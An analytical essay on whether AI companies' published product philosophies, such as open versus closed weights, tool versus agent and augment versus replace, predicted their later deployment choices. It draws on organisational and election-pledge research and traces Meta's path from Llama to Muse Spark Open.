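# Do AI companies' stated product philosophies predict their later deployment choices?

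## What AI companies say about their products, and what counts as a deployment choice

AI companies publish a good deal about what they intend to build. Some describe an assistant that leaves decisions to people, while others describe a system that carries out whole jobs. Some offer a model that customers can download and keep, while others offer a service that runs only on the company's own machines. A *stated product philosophy* is a company's public account of what sort of AI product it will build, for whom and on what terms, without a promise to take any particular action. A *deployment choice* is a decision about what to release, to whom, and with what autonomy, access and restrictions. The question is whether someone who had read a company's philosophy could have predicted its deployment choices better than someone who knew only how the company makes money.

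Outsiders ask whether a company's stated philosophy predicts its deployment choices because they usually have to commit before those choices are made. A business that builds its customer service on an AI model depends on decisions its supplier has not yet made. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed changing usage limits and the retirement of older models among the risks in its stock market prospectus, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. People choosing an employer are in a similar position. Many of Anthropic's employees joined for its safety mission, and the company warned investors that morale could fall and employees could leave if they came to feel it was not living up to those values, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

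Governments have to decide how much to leave to the companies' promises, and the people who try to inform that decision also depend heavily on company statements. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes a safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, working largely from public policies, research, press reports and the companies' own disclosures. The institute also sent the companies a survey, which four did not answer.

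*Artificial Guarantees*, a list by the campaign group ControlAI, compares what AI companies and their leaders said with what they did. The list is old enough to give Anthropic's valuation as $18.4 billion. In one entry, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns that AI could cause large-scale destruction within one to three years. The entry contrasts this warning with the company's lobbying over safety standards in California. The warning was a forecast and made no promise about any bill, so the lobbying did not break one, though the contrast may be embarrassing. Other entries concern statements much closer to promises. The list does not separate these from forecasts, so readers who want to know whether companies keep their word have to do that themselves.

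### Four kinds of statement

A *mission* is a company's statement of the good it hopes to do in the world, and it is the vaguest thing the company publishes about itself. Anthropic's charter gives its purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Almost any decision fits that purpose, so the company could cite it to justify either releasing a powerful model or holding one back.

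A product philosophy is narrower. Mistral, a French developer, told Axios that its models are open weight, which means that "enterprises decide how they're fine-tuned and deployed". (Weights are the numbers that make up a model.) An outsider can partly check this statement, since offering Mistral's best models only through its own servers would seem to contradict it. But Mistral named no particular model or date, and it did not promise to release its next model on the same terms.

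A *voluntary safety commitment* is a public promise, not required by law, to take or avoid a specific action for safety reasons. For example, several companies promised to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped those pledges.

AI companies usually put their promises about severe risks in a *safety framework*, a document that sets out how the company will measure those risks and what it will do at set thresholds. A typical framework starts from a danger, such as a model that could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. It then describes how the company will test for that ability and what protections it must have in place before going further with a model that has it. A promise in this form is usually called an *if-then commitment*: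 if a model reaches a given capability, the company adds a given safeguard or pauses. Each company writes its own framework and can change it.

A *legal duty* is an obligation that a court or regulator can enforce. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh more than profit. The company states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, that it is "required to balance" its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its public benefit purpose. That purpose is the mission quoted above, word for word. Delaware law therefore gives the mission some force but doesn't make it more exact, and a board that weighed all three and then chose the most profitable option would arguably have done its duty. The same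 cover also includes a rule that is easier to check, because it depends only on dates: nobody may sell the shares until the registration takes effect.

The order from vague to exact therefore holds only roughly. Legal duties differ mainly in that someone other than the company can enforce them. A well-drafted voluntary commitment can be much more precise than a legal duty to balance interests and still leave outsiders with no remedy if the company abandons it.

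### Weights, releases and deployment choices

The AI models these companies sell are stored as very large files of numbers, called *weights* or parameters. During training, software gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and further training shapes how it responds to people. Anyone who has the finished file and enough computing power can run the model. They can also train it further, which engineers call fine-tuning, and this can remove safeguards that the original developer put in. A company cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them.

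A *release* makes a model, or a product built on one, available to people outside the company. The company may give a few chosen testers access, open the model to every paying customer, or post the weights for anyone to download. Anthropic first offered Claude Code, its programming agent, and Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, as "research previews", a label for early versions still being tested.

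Deployment choices include more than releases of new models. Rijo reported that Anthropic began merging its agent, Cowork, with its chat application, Claude.ai, in September 2026. The merger required no new model, but it is a deployment choice because it made an agent available to people who had come to ask a question. A company also makes a deployment choice when it withholds a model or forbids customers to use it for some purpose.

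Restrictions can be weaker in practice than on paper. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were using its models in violation of its policies or terms of service, according to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. Only the choice to forbid a use, not the success of the ban, bears directly on whether a company did as it said it would.

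Research papers, forecasts and lobbying are not deployment choices. Lobbying doesn't make a product available to users, though it is useful evidence of how seriously a company takes its own philosophy.

### Open or closed, tool or agent, augment or replace

Most product philosophies take a position on at least one of three contrasts.

A company can make a model *open* by letting others download its weights (the trained parameters), or keep it *closed*, so that people can use it only through the company's service or a partner's. The maker of a closed model can watch for misuse, change the model or cut off a customer, while users of an open model can keep running the same version for years, whatever its maker does next. A rival can still query a closed model a huge number of times and train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Some outside experts told Fried or said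 publicly that they suspect distillation is behind much of Anthropic's rule-breaking revenue.

*Tool or agent* concerns who makes the decisions during a task. A tool answers or acts only when asked and leaves each decision to a person. An agent pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world with little supervision. For example, a chat assistant answers a question about a company's sales, while an agent opens the spreadsheet and does the work in it. One application may now do both. In the merged Claude application, a user can go from a simple question to a long task in one conversation, so the contrast often applies to a way of using a product rather than to the whole product.

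The *augment or replace* contrast is between products built to help workers do more and products built to do the work without them. It is the hardest of the contrasts to judge from a product, because the buyer decides whether to keep the staff. Anthropic calls its agents "Virtual Collaborators" and says they "work alongside humans". The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recent recovery partly to agents that help customers automate work. The companies sell rather similar software, and the difference in wording does not determine what happens to the people who used to do those tasks.

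Whether a model is open or closed, whether it is used as a tool or an agent, and whether it helps workers or displaces them are separate questions. A programmer can download an open-weight model and write a short program that gives it a goal, runs the commands it proposes, feeds back the results and repeats. Left running overnight, this is an agent, and the company that trained the model cannot stop it. A translation service that runs on its maker's servers and returns a translation only when someone pastes in a text is closed, but it is a tool. Yet the translation service may put translators out of work, while the agent may help the programmer get more done.

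A company can keep to its stated philosophy on one deployment choice while changing course on another. It might keep every model closed, as it said it would, but turn a chat tool into an agent. A single verdict on the company's consistency would hide that change, which is what a buyer or regulator most needs to know about.

### The companies and how they earn money

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sells subscriptions to the public and access to its models and agents to businesses. Greg Brockman, its president, said in early November 2026 that business customers now bring in more than half of its revenue, according to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*, a short item from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, but the adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses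 widen*. Annualised revenue, which projects the current pace of sales over a year, was about $50 billion at the end of September and unchanged at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

Anthropic sells its Claude models mainly to businesses. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* estimates that they account for roughly 80% of its revenue. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Its revenue is only roughly comparable with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. In November 2026 Anthropic listed on Nasdaq and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, so it now also answers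 to public shareholders.

Anthropic's pricing matters for the contrast between tools and agents because the company earns more when customers use agents, whatever it believes about them. Many customers pay by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and an agent working through a long task uses many more tokens than a chatbot giving one answer. According to Morningstar, as customers deploy more agents and those agents complete more steps, the extra cost flows to Anthropic as revenue. These customers make no commitment beyond the near term, whereas Anthropic has signed computing commitments of $637 billion, which run for years and include minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity.

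Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops the Gemini models and can rely on its parent company's other income. Alphabet, which owns Google, took in $127.58 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). About half came from search and related business, where Google sells advertising, and $30.71 billion came from cloud computing, roughly double the amount a year earlier. The Gemini app has a billion users.

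Microsoft sells AI assistants under the name Copilot, largely as part of its office software, and rents out computing power through its cloud service. It also profits from other developers' models. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces that Microsoft, Amazon and Google run, and all three both invest in Anthropic and compete with it.

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and earns most of its money from advertising, so it can afford to give away an assistant, or even a model, as long as people keep using its services.

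xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes the Grok models and sells subscriptions and access to them. It is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which has a second source of AI income: Anthropic expects its payments to SpaceX for computing to reach $3.1 billion a month, as Fried reported, although either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Musk's company thus earns money from the success of one of Grok's main competitors.

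Mistral, based in Paris, is the smallest of these businesses. It lets anyone download many of its models and earns its money by hosting models for customers and helping businesses adapt and run them. When Mistral argues that customers should control their own models, it is also describing the service it sells.

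## What it means for a statement to predict a decision

A company can keep its word without its statement having helped anyone predict what it would do. Suppose a company says it will publish its models' weights, and then does. If publishing was profitable, rivals that had promised nothing probably published too, and an outsider who looked only at the company's business would also have predicted the release.

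The *predictive value* of a statement is therefore a difference between two rates. Take how often companies that made the statement acted on it, and subtract how often companies that did not make it acted the same way, comparing only companies with the same incentives:

predictive value = P(act | statement, incentives) − P(act | no statement, same incentives)

### An invented example

In an invented example, twenty AI firms promise open weights, and 16 of them later release a model for download. Another twenty say nothing on the subject, and 14 of them release one anyway. The rates are 80% and 70%, so firms that make the promise seem ten percentage points more likely to release a model.

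The next step is to sort the firms by whether openness is profitable for them. It might be profitable for a firm that sells hosting and support around a free model, but not for one that charges for access to the model itself.

| | Firms that promised | Firms that said nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness pays | 14 of 15 released (93%) | 13 of 14 released (93%) | under 1 point |
| Openness does not pay | 2 of 5 released (40%) | 1 of 6 released (17%) | 23 points |
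| All firms | 16 of 20 released (80%) | 14 of 20 released (70%) | 10 points |

Where openness is profitable, nearly every firm releases its weights, so a promise makes almost no difference. Where it is not, the release rate is 23 percentage points higher among firms that promised openness than among those that did not. The overall gap of ten points matches neither case, and part of it arises because slightly more of the promisers were in businesses where openness is profitable. If the promisers had released at the same rates as silent firms in the same position, between 14 and 15 of them would have released their weights. The promise is associated with about one extra release in twenty firms, almost entirely among firms that stood to lose by releasing.

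Most of the evidence about whether a company's stated philosophy affects its decisions comes from occasions when following it would lose the company money, market position or political favour. Mistral's business depends on open models, so another open release is weak evidence about its beliefs. Publishing a model that would have earned more as a closed one would be much better evidence.

A statement can have predictive value and still be unreliable. Three of the five invented firms that faced a cost broke their promise. A promise of open weights from such a firm raises the estimated chance of a release from 17% to 40%, but a release is still less likely than not.

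The 23-point gap is also fragile, because it would have shrunk to three points if one more of those five firms had withheld its weights. Any percentage calculated for the leading AI companies would be just as fragile, since there are only a handful of them. Most have also said something about openness, agents and jobs, which leaves few silent companies to compare them with. The practical substitute is a forecast from incentives alone, meaning what someone who knew the company's business but had read none of its statements would have expected it to do.

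Even a reliable difference between companies that made a promise and companies that didn't would not explain why the promise predicts the decision. The promise may bind the company, or the company's leaders may have already wanted openness and said so. A customer doesn't need to know which is true, but a government considering asking for more promises does, because a reluctant company can make the same promise without sharing the motive.

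### Why founders' plans might last

The main reason to expect a company's philosophy to predict its later decisions is that founders hire people who fit their plans. Those people build routines around the plans, which makes the plans hard to drop when they become inconvenient. Sociologists call this *imprinting*. The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, a long study of Silicon Valley start-ups, tested the idea on founders' plans for managing staff.

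*The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) reports the project's first results. The researchers identified 676 technology firms no more than ten years old with at least ten employees. They approached 250, and 100 agreed to take part. Interviewers asked each founder whether they had started with an organisational "model or blueprint" in mind, and roughly two-thirds could describe one. The researchers then coded the answers by what would keep employees at the firm, how the firm would control their work and how it would choose them. Four types emerged. "Star" founders wanted elite recruits with a lot of autonomy, and "engineering" founders wanted skilled people who cared about hard problems and oversaw each other's work. "Commitment" founders wanted the firm to be like a family, while "factory" founders offered pay for supervised work.

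At 82% of the firms, a different person reported which personnel practices the firm had adopted and when. The founder's type was associated with significant differences in 18 of 25 practices, after the researchers controlled for industry, size and age. For example, star firms were quick to grant stock options, and commitment firms were quick to check recruits' backgrounds.

Founders' plans also outlived the founding period, though far from always. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) compared each founder's plan with that of the chief executive at the time the firm joined the project. The two matched at 94 of 156 firms (60%), but in just over half of those matches neither plan fitted a recognised type. Of the 86 founders whose plans did fit one, 46 had a chief executive whose plan was of the same type. Random pairing would have produced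 about 14 such matches, so the founder's plan was informative, but an outsider who used it to predict the chief executive's would have been wrong nearly half the time.

Firms that changed their blueprint failed at about three times the rate of otherwise similar firms, whereas bringing in an outsider as chief executive did not appreciably change the failure rate. In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) found a likely reason. More employees left after a change of blueprint, especially the most senior ones, and their departures hurt the firm's later performance. Anthropic warned its investors of a similar risk, that employees who had joined for its safety mission might leave. If staff do behave this way, a company has a commercial incentive to keep to a philosophy they believe in.

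Founders described their original plans years later and may have adjusted their accounts to fit what the firm had become. Hannan and colleagues had fairly good evidence against this. The founder's recalled plan predicted how bureaucratic the firm was at the time of the study, but the current chief executive's account did not. If people had been fitting their accounts to the present, the chief executive's should have been the better predictor.

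The larger difficulty is generalizing from these plans to AI companies' product statements. The founders were talking to researchers about their staff, while companies write product philosophies for customers, investors and politicians. A product philosophy also costs almost nothing to publish, which makes it what economists call cheap talk, so it probably predicts decisions less well than the founders' plans.

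### The case for incentives

The rival explanation is that companies adopt whatever philosophy suits their business and change it when the business changes. Some of the Stanford evidence fits this fairly well. Of the 15 medical technology firms in the first sample, 80% had star founders, compared with 17% of the other firms, so a founder's line of work strongly influenced the blueprint.

Baron and colleagues also looked at how soon firms appointed a full-time personnel manager. Star, engineering and commitment firms did so at a rate at least eight times that of factory firms. The researchers reported in a footnote that this effect shrank substantially and lost statistical significance once they controlled for the founder's intended business strategy. As with the promise in the invented example where openness was good for business, a difference between firms largely disappeared when the comparison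 took their commercial position into account. But this is only one outcome, and their analysis of the 25 practices did not control for strategy, so it is unclear how many of the 18 differences would have survived.

Financial pressure could also lead a firm to abandon its blueprint. Rigoglioso (2007), summarising the project for Stanford's business school, reported that some firms began managing people more tightly under pressure from investors, particularly when cash was short. The evidence was anecdotal and came from interviews, but it describes a hard test of a firm's plans, because a cash shortage makes them difficult to keep.

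Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2009), in *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?*, followed 50 firms backed by venture capital from an early business plan to a stock market listing and, where possible, for about three years afterwards. Only one changed its core line of business, but just 44% of the chief executives at the last stage had held the job when the firm wrote its plan. Firms that already had more patents and other assets that a founder could not take with them replaced more of their managers. The firms mostly kept to their plans, but the reason seems to have been the property and the market they had acquired, more than anyone's convictions.

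A "line of business" is also a very broad thing to predict, since a firm could widen its range of products considerably without counting as having changed. By that standard, all the AI companies have done what they said they would do, which was to build AI. Whether a company will publish its weights or let its product act without supervision is a much more specific question.

The two explanations give different forecasts only in costly tests, so a long record of cheap consistency can't settle the argument between them.

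### How political scientists score promises

Political parties also make public statements to win support and later get the power to act on them. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) examined over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that went into government at least partly fulfilled a clear majority of their pledges. In the United States, the average for the president's party was over 60%.

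A draft of the article by Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), based on a slightly smaller set of 18,743 pledges, explains the method. The researchers searched each party's manifesto for pledges, counting any sentence that committed the party to an action or outcome that someone could later check. Soft wording such as "we support" was acceptable if the thing supported was specific, but a firm promise that the government would show "respect for families" did not count, because no evidence could show whether it had happened. The researchers then used laws, budgets and other records to mark each pledge as fully, partially or not fulfilled.

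Nine researchers read part of one Canadian manifesto to test whether they would identify the same pledges. On average, any two of them agreed 74% of the time about which statements were pledges. When seven researchers used the same evidence to judge whether 40 pledges had been fulfilled, average agreement was 93%. Deciding what counted as a pledge was harder than deciding whether the party had kept it. Arguments about AI companies often have the same problem, because people who disagree about whether a company broke a promise may actually disagree about whether it made one.

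In the draft, governing parties at least partly fulfilled 59% of their pledges, and British governing parties fulfilled 86%. Some of these pledges would have been fulfilled whoever won. In Germany, 45% of the pledges made by parties that ended up in opposition were also at least partly fulfilled, because governments had made similar promises, took up popular ideas, or did things that any government would have done. Opposition parties are an imperfect comparison for firms that make no statement, since they made promises too, but their record shows that a promise can be fulfilled without help from the party that made it.

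Governing parties kept 89% of their promises to leave things as they were, compared with 56% of their promises to change something. A company that promises to keep selling access to closed models is making the first kind of promise, which is easier to keep.

"Somewhat more than half" also seems a reasonable starting guess for AI companies. The figure could be higher because parties that governed alone did better than parties in coalitions, and a chief executive usually has no coalition partner to persuade. It could be lower because a party has to face voters who can punish it, and its opponents will remind them of the manifesto, while an AI company has no fixed date on which it must answer for what it said.

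### Rules for scoring an AI company's statement

The same approach works for AI companies, and researchers have since scored the safety commitments that companies made to the White House in a similar way. For product philosophies, four verdicts are enough:

- *Kept*: the company honoured the statement as written.
- *Narrowed*: it honoured the statement in part, for instance by publishing its small models after promising to publish them all.
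- *Reversed*: it did something that contradicts the statement.
- *Untestable*: the statement is too vague for any likely decision to contradict it.

A statement can predict a decision only if it is dated before the decision. A philosophy that a company publishes alongside a product describes the product rather than predicting it. The forecast from incentives must also rest on what outsiders could know beforehand, such as how the company earned its revenue. Otherwise, it is too easy to conclude that whatever the company did must have been profitable.

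A statement that sets a deadline is judged at the deadline. An open-ended statement counts as kept until the company withdraws it or acts against it, so *kept* means only "kept so far". The time between statement and decision also matters, because a philosophy that lasted eight years was more useful to customers than one that lasted eight months.

Only statements made on the company's behalf count. These are its own publications and public remarks about its products by its chief executive or someone else who speaks for it. An engineer's personal opinion or a critic's paraphrase does not count because it does not commit the company.

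Companies sometimes announce a change of policy before they act on it. This is more honest than changing quietly, but the verdict on the original statement is still *reversed* (or *narrowed*, if part of the policy survives), because anyone who relied on it made a wrong forecast. The new statement gets its own date and verdict. If the original statement included a condition, such as a promise to publish a model's weights unless testing finds a serious danger, a company that finds such a danger and withholds them has kept its promise. But if the company alone decides what counts as serious, the promise may be almost untestable.

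Two entries in ControlAI's list of alleged inconsistencies show how the rules work. In one, ControlAI describes OpenAI as stating that it "understands the need for AI regulations and cares about AI safety", and contrasts this with the company's lobbying for lighter regulation in the European Union. The statement is untestable because a company can want regulation and still dislike a particular law, and it is hard to think of a product that would prove OpenAI did not care about safety.

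ControlAI's other entry is a promise by Anthropic that it "will not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities". ControlAI contrasts this with the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic itself advertised as raising "the industry bar for intelligence". The promise is specific enough for a later decision to break it, and keeping it would have been costly because incentives plainly favoured selling the better model. On ControlAI's wording, the verdict is *reversed*. But the list gives no date or named speaker for the promise, and the words are ControlAI's summary. A summary can easily turn "we would rather not" into "we will not", and the two deserve different verdicts, so this one is provisional until someone produces the original.

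### What a list of broken promises leaves out

ControlAI's list collects inconsistencies and broken promises, so it leaves out promises that companies kept. A similar list for the 40 invented firms would include the four that promised open weights and did not release them. It would omit the 16 that kept their promise and all the firms that made no promise, so a reader could not calculate either of the two rates needed to measure predictive value. The list can still show that a particular company broke a particular promise, but not how often companies break their promises.

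Counting entries makes the problem worse, because one remark can appear in several of them. ControlAI cites Sam Altman's comment that AI going badly could mean "lights out for all of us" in more than one of its entries on OpenAI, each time contrasting it with a milder remark he made later.

Selection can also make companies seem more faithful to their stated plans than they are. Kaplan and colleagues' main sample included only firms that went public, so it excluded start-ups that abandoned their plans and then collapsed. A company's own account of its promises is likely to be biased in the same direction.

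People seem to remember broken promises more than kept ones. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2018) found that the coalition that took office in Germany in 2013 had wholly or partly fulfilled almost 80% of the 188 promises in its coalition agreement, but only 13% of eligible voters believed it had fulfilled at least a large part of them. Voters may have given more weight to the promises they cared about, whereas a simple count treats all promises equally. But Thomson and colleagues report that people can often judge correctly whether a party kept a specific promise, even though most are sceptical about promises in general. That is a good reason to check AI companies' statements one by one rather than rely on an overall impression formed from the reversals that made the news.

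Vague statements can make a company's record look better than it is. If they count as kept, a company can improve its score by publishing more of them. If they are left out, a company that has never said anything definite looks no worse than one that made a few clear promises and kept them. They should be counted separately, so that customers can see how little a company has ruled out when most of its statements are untestable.

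## Open or closed model weights

Several AI companies have called themselves or their models open, but people who used that word to predict the companies' later choices have often been wrong. A developer can open at least five different things, and opening one does not commit it to opening the rest.

### Five things a developer can open

A developer can publish a *paper* that explains how it built a model and how well the model performs. It can publish the *code* that trains or runs the model, although training code is of limited use to anyone who can't afford the computing. If it publishes the *weights*, other people can run the model without paying to train it again. The *licence* sets what they may do with the weights. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT allows almost anything, including selling a product built on the model, while stricter ones forbid commercial use or exclude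 large companies. The developer can also publish the *training data*, or at least describe it, so that outsiders can study what the model learned from.

Hardly any commercial developer releases everything that goes into making a model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, does so for its OLMo models. Muse Glimmer, a small model from Meta, is more typical. People can download and alter it but, as Jewish World Review noted, they don't get everything that went into making it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024 that requires weights, code, detailed information about the training data and permission to use the model for any purpose. By that standard, most models that companies call open source are only open weight.

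A developer can also become more open in one respect and less open in another. When Meta published its first Llama model in February 2023, the paper listed the training datasets and each one's share of the data, but the licence allowed only non-commercial research. Llama 2, released five months later, had a licence that let most businesses use it for free, but its paper disclosed far less about the training data.

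A closed model can still come with some information about its data. Meta launched Muse Spark without weights in April 2026 but published a summary of its training data, which European law required whatever Meta thought about openness. AIAL's *Muse Spark*, an assessment by an accountability research group in Dublin, gives the summary 72% for transparency and 48% for usefulness, among other scores.

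The word "open" also doesn't specify which models a company will publish or when. A company could publish one small model a year, keep the rest on its own servers and still truthfully say it supports open AI. A useful forecast would specify the model, the licence and a date.

### Meta's case for openness

Meta gave the weights of the first Llama to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In July 2023, Meta itself released the weights of Llama 2 widely, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence. According to Fortune (2023), Meta argued that openness would make the models safer because outside developers would find problems that Meta could then fix. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was "just not wise".

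Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for open models in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay published with Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. Meta presented Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters, as a match for the best closed models. Zuckerberg wrote that developers wanted models they could adapt and control. He complained that Apple's rules for its phones had long limited what Meta could build, and he did not want to depend on a rival's AI in the same way. He also thought wide access was safer, since many institutions could inspect the models and keep bad actors in check.

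Zuckerberg's argument about money matters most for prediction. He wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research". Fortune (2025) quoted the line a year later and reported that most leading developers keep their models private because rivals can copy a published model, adapt it or drive down its price. His reason for publishing therefore held only as long as Meta did not sell access to its models.

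Zuckerberg's statements probably helped outsiders predict in 2024 that Meta would publish its largest model as well as its small ones. An outsider might well have predicted Llama from Meta's reliance on advertising alone, but Google also earns a great deal from advertising, and it published only its smaller Gemma models while keeping its flagship Gemini models closed. The comparison is imperfect because Google sells access to Gemini through its cloud business.

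In April 2024, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta had not committed to releasing everything it made, and that it would hold back a model if some new ability made release irresponsible. He was more confident in the July essay, where he said Meta was committed to open source AI and predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025. If both the commitment and the prediction held, anyone would be able to download the industry's best model.

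Critics panned Llama 4, released in April 2025, and Meta later admitted that it had used specialised, unreleased versions to raise the benchmark scores (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its first chief AI officer.

Zuckerberg's next major statement was *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter dated 30 July 2025. He still wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence (AI more capable than people) as broadly as possible. But he wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". TechCrunch interpreted the letter to mean that openness might no longer be the default for Meta's best models (*Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of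 its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*).

Zuckerberg's promise to be careful about what Meta releases can't be tested, because Meta could publish everything or nothing and still claim to have been careful. But comparing his letter with his essay from the previous year shows that he had stopped making an unqualified case for open models. Meta launched a closed model eight months after the letter.

### Muse Spark and the promise of August 2026

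Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's new laboratory, on 8 April 2026. Meta ran it in its own apps and offered a "private preview" to selected partners. Kahn pointed out that it was more closed than rivals' paid models, because most outside developers couldn't buy access.

Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would later include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported that Meta planned to release a version of Muse Spark itself under an open-source licence. Neither report gave a date.

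Wang gave mainly safety reasons for the closed release. According to Particle.news' *Meta’s AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*, he told Bloomberg that Meta's earlier approach no longer suited its most advanced models, and that the company had kept Muse Spark proprietary after early training showed elevated risks, including biological ones.

Fortune (2026) dates Meta's turn away from open models to the Scale AI deal. Meta has since started selling model access to developers in general, through a service its developer site advertises as "self-serve". Zuckerberg's 2024 argument relied on Meta not selling access to models, which is no longer true.

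On 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg published Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that the safest future is one in which so many people and companies have powerful AI that they can check one another. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he wrote, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would become fairer. He also argued that wide access would help cybersecurity defenders find and repair flaws. He was less certain about biological weapons, where he saw few precedents to learn from, and wrote that society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples began to appear. The lawyer analogy is weakest for biological weapons, because a vaccine can take much longer to make and distribute than a pathogen takes to spread.

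The essay gave little detail about Meta's own plans. It said Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", without specifying how many or how large. The accompanying announcements were more specific. Meta published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, and said it would open the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported similar timing.

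This promise seemed to require Meta to give up something valuable, because Muse Spark 1.2 was then its most advanced model on the market (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*). But the model's value to Meta fell before the company published it. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September and had not decided whether to open that version (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 12 October it launched Muse Wonder, part of a family that it said could compete at the frontier (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). Meta kept Muse Wonder's weights closed.

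Muse Spark Open followed three days later, on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, that can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers together. The headline of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the promised version. Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) reports that Meta had given the model extra safety training, which probably lowered its score by about one point on a widely used index of model ability.

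Meta described Muse Spark Open's licence as having "limited commercial terms". According to Lambert, companies that use the model in products must display "Built with Muse" and accept a list of forbidden uses, and those with total revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta. The terms also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether a developer can safely train another model on those outputs. Lambert expected many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations, but a cautious company would find Muse Spark Open much less open than Glimmer, which has an Apache 2.0 licence.

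In October, Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). A headline from the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026), describes the same policy. Wang also said that he expected open-source AI to dominate the industry and wanted its development to stay centred in the United States.

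Wang's safety reason is hard to assess. Meta had kept the original Muse Spark closed partly because of biological risk, and six months later it published the weights of a newer version. The risk may have turned out to be smaller than Meta feared, or the company may have thought the additional safety training dealt with it. Meta reported that the model met the release thresholds in its safety framework and said a full evaluation report would follow. But anyone who has the weights can train the safeguards away, so the model's behavior as Meta shipped it doesn't fully show the risk.

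Kitson contrasted the closed Muse Wonder with Zuckerberg's view that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. In the August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that the most dangerous scenario would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep "them for themselves". Meta launched Muse Wonder as a product, so people outside the company can use it even though it is closed. The decision fits poorly with the spirit of the essay but does not contradict Zuckerberg's words.

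Meta's general commitment to open source AI, made in July 2024, counts as *narrowed* because Meta still publishes capable models but no longer its best ones. Meta *kept* its August promise, although "a few weeks" became nine and a half. The promise was useful to developers, who could not have worked out from Meta's business which model to expect that autumn. It is weaker evidence of conviction, since Meta already had two better models by the time it released the promised one.

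### OpenAI, from papers to closed models and partly back

OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015. Its launch post, *Introducing OpenAI*, said that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", as papers, blog posts or code, and that the organisation would share any patents with the world. The post was mostly about research and did not mention weights, though many people later accused OpenAI of breaking a promise to publish its models.

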